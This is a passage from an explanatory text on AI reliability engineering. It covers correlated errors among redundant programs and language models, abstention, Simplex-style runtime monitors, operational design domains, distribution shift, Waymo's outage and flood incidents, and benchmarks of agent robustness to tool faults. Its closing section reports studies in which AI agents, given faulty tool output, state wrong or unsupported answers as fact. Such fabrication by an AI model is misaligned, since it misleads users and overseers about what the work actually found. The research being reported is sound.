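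We can express the same limit as an effective number of voters, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which never exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.4, nine voters are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones, and adding more voters can't raise that above 2.5. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) recommends reporting the effective number alongside the actual one.

### Do separately written programs fail independently?

Redundancy works well against physical wear because worn parts tend to fail at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that redundancy does not automatically work as well for software. Three copies of a program contain the same bugs. In N-version programming, separate teams therefore each write a program from the same specification, and the system takes a vote of the programs' outputs.

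*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that had to decide, from simulated radar echoes, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program they had good reason to trust.

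Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not in rounded arithmetic. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem might be harder than others, so that different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which they had revised after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

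Uneven difficulty among inputs is enough to produce this result, even if the programmers have no contact. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random half of those and on none of the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If these failures were independent, two given programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but they actually do so on 0.25%, a hundred times as many.

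The experiment used small programs written by students, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that it would generalise. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that the most critical systems need.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used the same specification and 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test, and 27 of those programs never failed in a million tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, when 115 such inputs were expected. The most common mistake was again geometric. Programs computed the circle through three points instead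 of the smallest circle containing them.

Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures, and any two better programs can outvote it. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because two or more of their members were wrong on the same inputs.

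*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs written by twelve language models on 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24%. Mixing programming languages helped a little, and varying the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, where redundancy would be most useful.

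### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies. But random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and even unrelated respondents might well choose the same one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found higher agreement, 87%, and attributed much of it to attractive wrong options.

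Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with an expected number of less than one if their errors were independent. The annotators disagreed strongly on a third of the items, so some of these shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

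| Test | Voters | Accuracy of the vote | Best single model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% | Kohli |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% | Kohli |
| Choice of explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% | Kohli |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% | *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* |

The best single model is a demanding baseline for voting, because we only learn which model is best after marking the answers. On the first test in the table, the nine models averaged 67.5%, so the vote was 4.5 points better, on average, than a model picked at random. Voting is therefore useful when we can't tell which model to trust, but using the best model is better when we can identify it.

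In the Colombian test, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote. Sometimes no model gives the right answer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). No method of choosing among their answers, including voting, could exceed 94.8% accuracy. On multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that every model got wrong. When the same kind of question came without options, every model in the test failed on 10 out of 79. Given options, at least one of dozens of models will usually pick the right one, if only by luck.

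Chen also proves that how often a larger group of models fails together cannot be calculated from the correlations between pairs. Suppose three models each err on 10% of cases, and each pair errs together on 2%. If every pair errs together on the same cases, all three models are wrong on 2% of cases, and the majority is also wrong on 2%. If each pair errs together on different cases, all three are never wrong at once, but the majority is wrong on 6%. Developers therefore have to test the panel as a whole to know how it will perform.

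### What diversity buys

For two models, error rates and correlation do determine the result. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two redundant components each have a 20% error rate and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both are wrong at once 9.8% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while halving both error rates with the correlation still at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%.

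*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to 15 models from five families, estimating each model's verdicts from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method of reading the activations, shared acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Using a more accurate checker therefore helps more than using one from a different family.

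Chen also found that, across 455 groups of three models, voting scored an average of 10 points lower than the group's best member on hard questions, because weak models outvoted strong ones. When Chen chose models of similar quality, three different models scored an average of 2.7 points higher than three attempts by the best one.

It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from different architectures and how much from different training data. On one leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that a shared architecture added about 8 percentage points to the rate at which two models agreed when both were wrong, and a shared developer added about 7. Removing both would still leave a lot of agreement. Overlapping training data are an obvious possible cause, but none of these experiments varied the training data alone.

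Different types of sensors offer more fundamental diversity. Fog blinds three identical cameras together but hardly affects radar, which uses much longer wavelengths. But the sensors may still share a power cable or mounting. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

### Declining to answer

A system can also protect its users by giving no answer. Researchers have studied this reject option since 1970, according to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes C. K. Chow's 1970 rule, under which a model abstains when the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. If a wrong answer costs €100 and a human check costs €5, the model should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 5%.

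Developers usually set a threshold on the model's confidence, and the model abstains on cases below it. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 50 of 1,000 images, and 42 of those mistakes are among the 200 images with the lowest confidence. If it abstains on those 200, its error rate on the images it answers falls from 5% to 1%, at 80% coverage. Developers can fix the coverage and minimise the error rate, or fix the permitted error rate and maximise the coverage.

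The 1% is only an estimate. With 8 mistakes in 800 answers and a threshold fixed in advance, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1.8%. *ShiftGuard* (2026) describes a method by Geifman and El-Yaniv that uses a binomial confidence interval to choose a threshold with a guaranteed limit on the error rate.

Abstention works only if a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and confidence often stops doing so on unfamiliar inputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that classify satellite and aerial images. On normal images, accuracy rose when the models abstained on the least confident 10%. As the researchers corrupted the images more severely, this gain fell to zero. For the most overconfident models, abstaining eventually lowered accuracy, because the answers they discarded were right more often than the ones they kept. Those models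 would have done better by abstaining at random.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found a similar decline under several kinds of changed data and recommends combining abstention with a separate check for such changes. One such check, novelty rejection, rejects inputs that are too unlike the training data, whatever the model's confidence, for instance by measuring the distance between the network's internal representations of the input and of the training data.

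Disagreement between two models can also trigger abstention, but it misses the errors they share. In the example with 20% error rates and a correlation of 0.36, the second model exposes only about half of the first one's errors. Gorbett and colleagues detect some of the shared errors by asking both models about a claim and its opposite. If both models accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that it is larger, they share an error, and we can detect it without knowing the right answer. The method misses an error if both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

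### Stopping safely or having to continue

Abstaining is safe only if somebody or something can cope without the answer. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs controlled the signals. If the programs disagreed, the signals turned red and the trains stopped. This fail-safe design needs only two programs, because it does not matter which one is wrong.

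An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so it needs a fail-operational design, which continues to provide the essential service after a fault. Two programs are not enough for this unless something else can take over when they disagree. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that give a wing more lift at low speed. When their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected, which made the flap control fail-safe. The crew could still fly and land safely with backup procedures, so the aircraft as a whole was fail-operational.

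Many AI systems can stop more easily. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) suggests that software built on a language model should hand over to a person when something abnormal happens. For a chatbot that drafts letters, this delays the letter by a few minutes, but a car that stops on a motorway may create a new danger.

### A monitor with a simple backup

The textbook chapter *Safety* advises developers to treat every learned model as an unreliable component and build protection around it. In an example it borrows from Leveson, thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if the tank does burst, the pressure will be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve keeps the pressure down even in a tank with thin walls.

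A runtime monitor does a similar job for a learned controller. Suppose a neural network chooses a delivery robot's speed five times a second. Before the robot carries out each choice, a short program checks whether the robot could still brake in time if the next choice were dangerous. At speed v, with braking deceleration a and a time τ until the next check, the robot needs a distance of

vτ + v²/(2a)

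plus the error margin of its distance sensor. At 2 m/s, with a = 2 m/s², τ = 0.2 s and a sensor accurate to 10 cm, this is 0.4 + 1 + 0.1 = 1.5 m. If the nearest obstacle is closer than that, the monitor rejects the network's choice and a simple backup controller applies the brakes. Control engineers call this a Simplex architecture. They can verify the check and the braking routine, which take a few lines of code, without proving anything about the network.

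The proof holds only when its assumptions are true. On ice, the brakes may manage only 0.5 m/s², and the robot then needs 4.5 m to stop. The monitor must also detect obstacles independently of the network. If both rely on the same camera and object detector, both will miss any pedestrian the detector misses. Some tasks, such as diagnosing a tumour, have no backup as simple as the few lines of code that can stop a robot.

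### Will the fallback work when the system needs it?

A backup may sit idle for months, and a fault in it can go unnoticed all that time. If a backup breaks on average once in 10,000 hours and nobody notices until the next test, it is out of order about a third of the time with yearly tests, but less than 1% of the time with weekly tests. *Safety* suggests going further and deliberately inserting wrong predictions into the running product, so that its developers have to make the protection work. Such drills test the switch to the backup, but they cannot include situations that nobody has thought of.

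A human backup can be too slow. At 30 m/s, a car travels 150 m in the five seconds that a distracted driver might need to look up and take the wheel. Gutfraind and Bier recommend measures that respond to a detected problem only where there is enough time to intervene. Designers can create that time by having an automatic backup handle the first seconds and asking the person only for decisions that can wait. The person must also be able to keep up with the workload. A classifier that processes 1,000 images an hour and abstains on 20% of them sends its reviewer an image every 18 seconds on average.

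Monitors and voters can also break or raise false alarms, and Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can even reduce reliability because it adds components. Suppose a controller makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours, and a monitor catches 90% of these errors but also raises ten false alarms in that time. If every alarm brings a delivery robot safely to a halt, uncaught errors fall from 1 to 0.1, though some parcels arrive late. In an aircraft, each alarm might instead trigger a handover that fails 10% of the time. False alarms then cause 1 failure, justified alarms 0.09 and missed errors 0.1, for a total of 1.19, so the aircraft would be safer without the monitor. A simpler monitor is easier to verify, but its designers also have to count its false alarms. Reducing them from ten to two would cut the total to 0.39 failures, whereas catching every error but still raising ten false alarms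 would only cut it to 1.1.

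## What happens when conditions differ from those the system was designed for?

Monitors and backups act after something has gone wrong. Developers can also try to keep a system out of conditions it handles badly, but they first have to state which conditions it can handle.

### Writing down the conditions of use

The operational design domain can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and can require particular traffic or road features to be present or absent, according to *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI. The standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets out a hierarchy of such conditions so that different makers can describe their domains in the same terms.

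Mercedes-Benz sells Drive Pilot, a system that drives the car while a person stays ready to take over. California's vehicle regulator, the DMV, has approved it for a narrow range of conditions. Makers of medical devices state similar limits, usually under the name "intended use". The table compares the Drive Pilot permit with an invented example for software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays.

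| Condition | Drive Pilot in California | X-ray software (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Highways, no city or county streets | Hospital X-ray departments |
| Time or patients | Daylight | Adults |
| Limits | Up to 40 mph | Frontal images from three named scanner models |
| Exclusions | Construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog, flooded roads | Portable scanners, patients with only one lung |
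| Backup | The driver, when prompted | A radiologist, who reads every image |

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) points out that a system's operational design domain changes with every alteration to its sensors or design, so each domain applies to only one version of the system. If a maker fits a cheaper camera, for example, the domain may no longer include light fog.

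BSI (2023) notes that the place where a system runs may also contain conditions outside its design domain. This becomes more likely as the place becomes more open. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) compares a cleaning robot in an apartment with one in a park, which has to cope with changing weather, the seasons and uneven ground.

### Changes in inputs, in classes and in the right answer

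Tan and colleagues warn that using held-out test cases to measure accuracy relies on the data having the same distribution in training and in use. Suppose a model errs on 1% of dry-road images and 10% of wet-road images, and 5% of driving is on wet roads. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%. If wet roads rise to 40% of driving, the error rate becomes 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%, although the model has not changed.

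Statisticians write x for an input and y for its correct answer, and split their joint probability in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

The wet-road example is a covariate shift. The mix of inputs, p(x), changes, but the correct answer for any given image, p(y|x), stays the same.

In a label shift, the frequency of each class, p(y), changes, but its typical appearance, p(x|y), does not. Suppose the X-ray software detects 90% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, half of the flagged patients have it. In a clinic where only 1% of patients have pneumonia, about 8% of the flagged patients do. Developers can correct for this without retraining if they know the new frequency. If they do not, they can estimate it from the share of images that the software flags. That share is 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), where π is the frequency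 of pneumonia, so a share of 10.8% implies that π is 1%.

In a concept shift, the relation between the input and the correct answer, p(y|x), changes. For example, a city may reserve a lane for buses without repainting it. The road looks the same, but the correct route for a car is different. Monitoring the inputs can reveal a covariate shift, and monitoring the outputs can reveal a label shift, but neither would reveal a concept shift. To notice it, developers need correct answers for recent inputs, and these often arrive late.

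### What weather and wear do to sensors

Many covariate shifts begin in the sensor. Fog scatters light, so the contrast of an object at distance d falls in proportion to exp(−βd), where β is larger in thicker fog. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. At a visibility of 100 m, a vehicle 50 m ahead keeps about 22% of its contrast. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, loses more because its light crosses the fog twice. Only about 5% of the usual signal returns from 50 m.

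Camera images are noisier in low light. A pixel that collects N photons has a random error of about √N, so the error is 1% with 10,000 photons but 10% with 100. A longer exposure collects more light but makes the image more sensitive to vibration. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels shakes at 0.5 radians per second, an exposure of 10 milliseconds smears each point over 0.5 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 5 pixels. Heat also adds noise, because the current that an image sensor produces without light increases with temperature.

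Other problems persist from one image to the next. A splash of mud on the lens hides the same part of every frame, so averaging several frames doesn't help. If the camera mount bends by half a degree, an object 50 m away appears 44 cm from its true position. A camera that stops sending images is easy to detect, but one that keeps repeating its last frame is more dangerous because the model receives a clear but outdated picture of the road. Developers can detect this fault by checking the time of each frame or comparing the apparent motion with the wheel speed.

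### Testing models on damaged images

Developers can simulate many of these effects on a computer. Wang and colleagues distinguish corruption robustness, which concerns unintended changes such as blur, rain and transmission errors, from adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attacks. Adversarial tests usually search for the smallest change that causes the model to make a mistake, while corruption tests apply a fixed set of changes and count the mistakes.

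The best-known set is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. They applied 15 corruptions, including noise, motion blur, snow, fog and heavy image compression, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 3.75 million images. For each corruption c, they added up a model's error rates E over the five severities s and divided by the total for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

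CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 corruptions. A ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, misclassified about 24% of the clean images and about 60% of the corrupted ones. Its mean corruption error was about 77%.

This score measures accuracy on damaged images rather than robustness, because it doesn't account for how well the model does on clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also reported a relative version based on how much errors increase from clean to damaged images.

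ImageNet-C simulates fog by laying a haze pattern over the whole photograph, which obscures near and far objects alike, whereas real fog mostly hides distant ones. It also applies one corruption at a time, but a car on a winter evening may meet darkness, spray and a dirty lens together. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a system will work on any particular road. Testing language models requires different disturbances, and Tan and colleagues suggest testing chatbots on misspellings, grammatical variation and dialects.

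### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

If a system recognises that an input is unlike its training data, it can slow down or call for help. A simple detector uses a confidence threshold, as abstention does, and flags every input for which the system's confidence falls below it. Detectors can miss unfamiliar inputs or flag familiar ones, and moving the threshold makes one mistake rarer and the other more common. Researchers therefore often set the threshold so that 5% of familiar inputs are flagged, then report the share of unfamiliar inputs missed.

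In 2018, Liang, Li and Srikant tested a network trained on the small images of CIFAR-10 by showing it pictures from another collection. A simple detector missed 34.7% of these unfamiliar pictures. They reduced this to 4.3% by dividing the network's scores by a large temperature and slightly adjusting each picture to raise its top probability, which rises more for familiar pictures than for unfamiliar ones.

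A detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs can still produce mostly false alarms. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the detector also flags 5% of familiar inputs, we should expect about one justified alarm and 50 false ones per 1,000 inputs. The measured miss rate depends on which unfamiliar inputs the researchers chose for the test. Pictures from another collection may be much easier to detect than a familiar street under 30 cm of water.

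### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had prepared for this. Its cars treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car first sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

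According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, some traffic signals were already dark at noon, but the cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume. Replies slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as congestion. SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is apparently the number of stops, since far fewer cars were there.

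SFCTA reports that Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a hearing in March 2026 that city staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The city's emergency director said at the hearing that responders had to move many of the stalled cars, but Waymo's filing mentions only two such cases.

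Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Such a team can suddenly fall behind. In an invented example, 20 assistants who need 30 seconds per request can answer 40 requests a minute. At 36 requests a minute, cars wait only briefly. At 44, the backlog grows by four cars a minute, and after half an hour 120 cars are waiting, each for about three minutes. Waiting cars also block other cars, which may then need help. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, a problem that is hard to solve if the operator treats each car as independent.

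Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks. This could have cut cars off from their remote assistants, but Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests. If Waymo is right, this was a common-cause failure, which redundant parts don't protect against. The cars were designed to handle a dark traffic light, and remote assistants could help any one car that needed it, but with hundreds of lights dark at once, too many cars needed help for the service to handle.

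Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so staff can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out. According to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, a Waymo director told the hearing that cars there no longer need to ask before crossing a dark junction. This change shortens the queue by removing a check that Waymo had introduced out of caution, so it improves safety only if the cars rarely misjudge such junctions on their own. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has relative to its fleet, which makes it hard for outsiders to estimate how large an emergency the service could now handle.

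### Floods, and the limits of restricting use

In October 2025, Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) stated that the company's system could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures. Flooded roads were a separate problem. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road-safety regulator. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* describes what was apparently the same car being swept into a creek in San Antonio. Better detection alone would not have prevented this failure, because the system had already detected the water and needed a safer response to it.

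Waymo recalled all 3,791 vehicles with the affected software. It had no final remedy yet, so it narrowed the operating domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding. A month later, another empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. According to The Next Web, the flooding began before the National Weather Service had issued any warning, watch or advisory, and Waymo's restrictions relied partly on those alerts. Waymo then halted service in Atlanta and three Texas cities. Its San Antonio service had already been on hold since April.

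The problem returned in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, when several robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets and Waymo paused its service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, the company stopped its Bay Area service in advance because of forecast storms and very high tides (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). Stopping in advance means the cars don't have to recognise each flooded street, but it also prevents many rides that would have been safe.

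The pattern was similar in construction zones. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Despite earlier restrictions and fixes, three of its cars entered a closed section of U.S. Route 101 in November, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). California barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving throughout the country (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A ban on a whole class of road is easier to enforce than a ban on construction zones, because the map shows every freeway but may not show recent roadworks.

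### Comparing the remedies

The wet-road example shows roughly what each remedy can achieve. Suppose that training on more wet-road images lowers the error rate on wet roads from 10% to 4% but raises it on dry roads from 1% to 1.2%. Alternatively, the operator could keep the original model and ban driving on wet roads. The ban requires a monitor that detects wet roads, and a realistic monitor might stop the car on 80% of wet roads and, by mistake, on 5% of dry ones.

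| Remedy | Error rate, 5% wet roads | Error rate, 40% wet roads | Driving still possible, 40% wet roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.45% | 4.6% | 100% |
| More wet-road training data | 1.34% | 2.3% | 100% |
| Ban with perfect recognition | 1.0% | 1.0% | 60% |
| Ban with realistic monitor | 1.1% | 2.1% | 65% |

When wet roads make up 40% of driving, more training data brings almost as large an improvement as the realistic ban and doesn't interrupt the service. When wet roads make up 5%, more data lowers the error rate by only about 0.1 percentage points, compared with about 0.35 for the ban. More data also helps only with conditions the developers thought to include, and it can increase errors elsewhere. In a desert city where less than about 3% of driving is on wet roads, the retrained model would make more mistakes than the original.

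The model can also adapt during use. For example, many image networks rescale their internal values using averages from the training data, and they can replace these with averages from recent images. This can correct for a general loss of contrast in fog without anyone supplying new correct answers. But a model that receives only images of an empty motorway for an hour may adapt to them and become worse at city streets. Adaptation also can't correct a concept shift unless someone supplies new answers, and the adapted model is no longer exactly the one its developers tested.

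Restricting use is the only one of these remedies that can help before anyone understands why a model fails in some condition. I am reluctant to rely on it alone because a system that stops can itself be dangerous, as the power cut showed.

### Can a list of conditions ever be complete?

Critics can object that nobody can list every condition a system will meet. Even a short list has too many combinations to test in full, since 20 conditions that may each be present or absent give more than a million. The California DMV requires most manufacturers to drive at least 50,000 autonomous test miles throughout the intended domain before they apply to deploy. A condition that occurs in one mile out of 10,000 would occur in only about five of those miles.

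Developers can reply that the list need not be complete if it names only what is allowed and excludes everything else. The system then doesn't need a rule for every strange event, but it must detect when it has left the permitted conditions. Drive Pilot's permit has such a clause, excluding any weather found to affect the system's performance. The clause makes the list formally complete, but it shifts the difficulty to detection, which has its own error rates.

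The power cut is a harder case for this reply. Each car met a situation that its designers had foreseen, and checking one car's surroundings against a list of permitted conditions might have found nothing wrong. The unusual condition was the number of cars requesting help, which only the operator could see. A fleet's domain therefore also needs limits on the whole service, such as how many requests per minute its remote assistants can answer.

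## How well do AI agents cope with failing tools and changed interfaces?

A software agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a web search, a database or a payment service. A program around the model, called a scaffold, sends each call to the tool and returns the result to the model. These tools can fail or change. A server may take too long to respond, a database may return only half the rows, or an update may rename a field from `flight_number` to `flightNumber`. An agent's operational design domain would therefore have to list tools, versions and error rates instead of roads and weather.

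### Three robustness ratios

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure robustness to three kinds of disturbance. Each score is the agent's accuracy under the disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1:

R = min(accuracy under disturbance / normal accuracy, 1)

Tests of fault robustness make tools time out or return errors. Tests of environment robustness change the format of data and interfaces but not their meaning, for example by writing 14:00:00 as 2:00 PM. Tests of prompt robustness reword the user's request, with typos and abbreviations.

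The researchers, who work at Princeton University, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and they used only the 26 of its 50 airline tasks without known errors. They ran each task five times and had GPT-4o write five rewordings of it. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the overall scores:

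| Disturbance | Lowest score | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing tools | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Changed formats | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Reworded requests | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

Rewording the prompts hurt performance most, especially on GAIA. Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA*, an older table of 12 agents, lists prompt scores as low as 0.60. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline's tools give an agent few ways to act on a misreading, while an agent that misreads a GAIA question may start an entirely different web search. As of late November 2026, the tracker included no models released after May, so the scores may not hold for the newest models.

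The high fault scores are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem, because the agent rarely sees a fault. The test program injects a fault into 20% of calls, but according to the published pseudocode, the program itself then retries the call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent therefore sees a fault in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. An agent that makes ten calls per task would see no fault in about 81% of tasks. Timeouts and other explicit errors make up 90% of the faults, so the agent receives incomplete, malformed or empty data in only about two calls per 1,000.

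### Why the baseline matters

An agent whose accuracy falls from 90% to 72% under a disturbance scores 0.8 for robustness, while one that stays at 30% scores 1, even though the first still completes more than twice as many tasks. On the airline tasks, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists an accuracy of 20.5% and an overall robustness of 0.98, and its *GPT-5.5* page lists 79.5% and 0.97. Both models have a perfect score for faults. Choosing by overall robustness alone would therefore favour Claude 3 Haiku, despite its much lower accuracy.

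Rabanser and colleagues divide by normal accuracy to separate reliability from capability, and acknowledge that other choices are possible. The division can make a large change look small. When accuracy falls from 99% to 90%, the score is 0.91, but the agent fails ten times as often. Weak agents get noisier scores. One task out of 26 changes accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, which changes the ratio by 0.19 for an agent at 20.5% accuracy but only by 0.05 for one at 79.5%. I would report both accuracies next to every ratio.

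An agent's results also vary when nothing goes wrong. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks. Two undisturbed runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The figure was 59.6% with one timeout and 59.2% with one renamed parameter, both within the normal variation. Only the loss of a tool clearly lowered it, to 39.9%. Without a second undisturbed run, Kraishan would have attributed differences to the timeouts that mostly occur anyway.

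### ReliabilityBench

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) borrows from chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a service to see whether the rest keeps working. Its fault injector sits between the agent and its tools. Before each tool call, it randomly selects whether to inject a fault and which type. To inject a fault, it either returns an error message or runs the tool and alters the result.

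At the medium setting, 17.5% of calls have a fault. Of these faults, 25% are timeouts, 25% are rate limits (the service refuses a request because it has received too many), 20% are incomplete responses, 15% are changed formats and 15% are outdated data. The fault rate can also be set to 7.5% or 27.5%, but the reported experiments use only the medium setting.

The 20 tasks cover scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The two models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are now old. In a separate experiment on fault types, agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs with timeouts alone, 78 with incomplete responses, 77 with a mixture and 75 with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but agents succeeded in only two fewer runs with rate limits than with the mixture.

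Gupta also compared two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the model reviews its own failures. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%). The added review step didn't improve recovery here, though with so few faults the gap could be due to chance.

### When the tool returns wrong data without an error

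Incomplete data seemed almost harmless in Gupta's test but was the worst fault in a larger, more recent one. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks on a real file system, real databases and a local web server. They recorded 2,100 runs with faults and sorted the final answers into three groups. The table shows five of their nine fault types.

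| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact | No answer, or admitted failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

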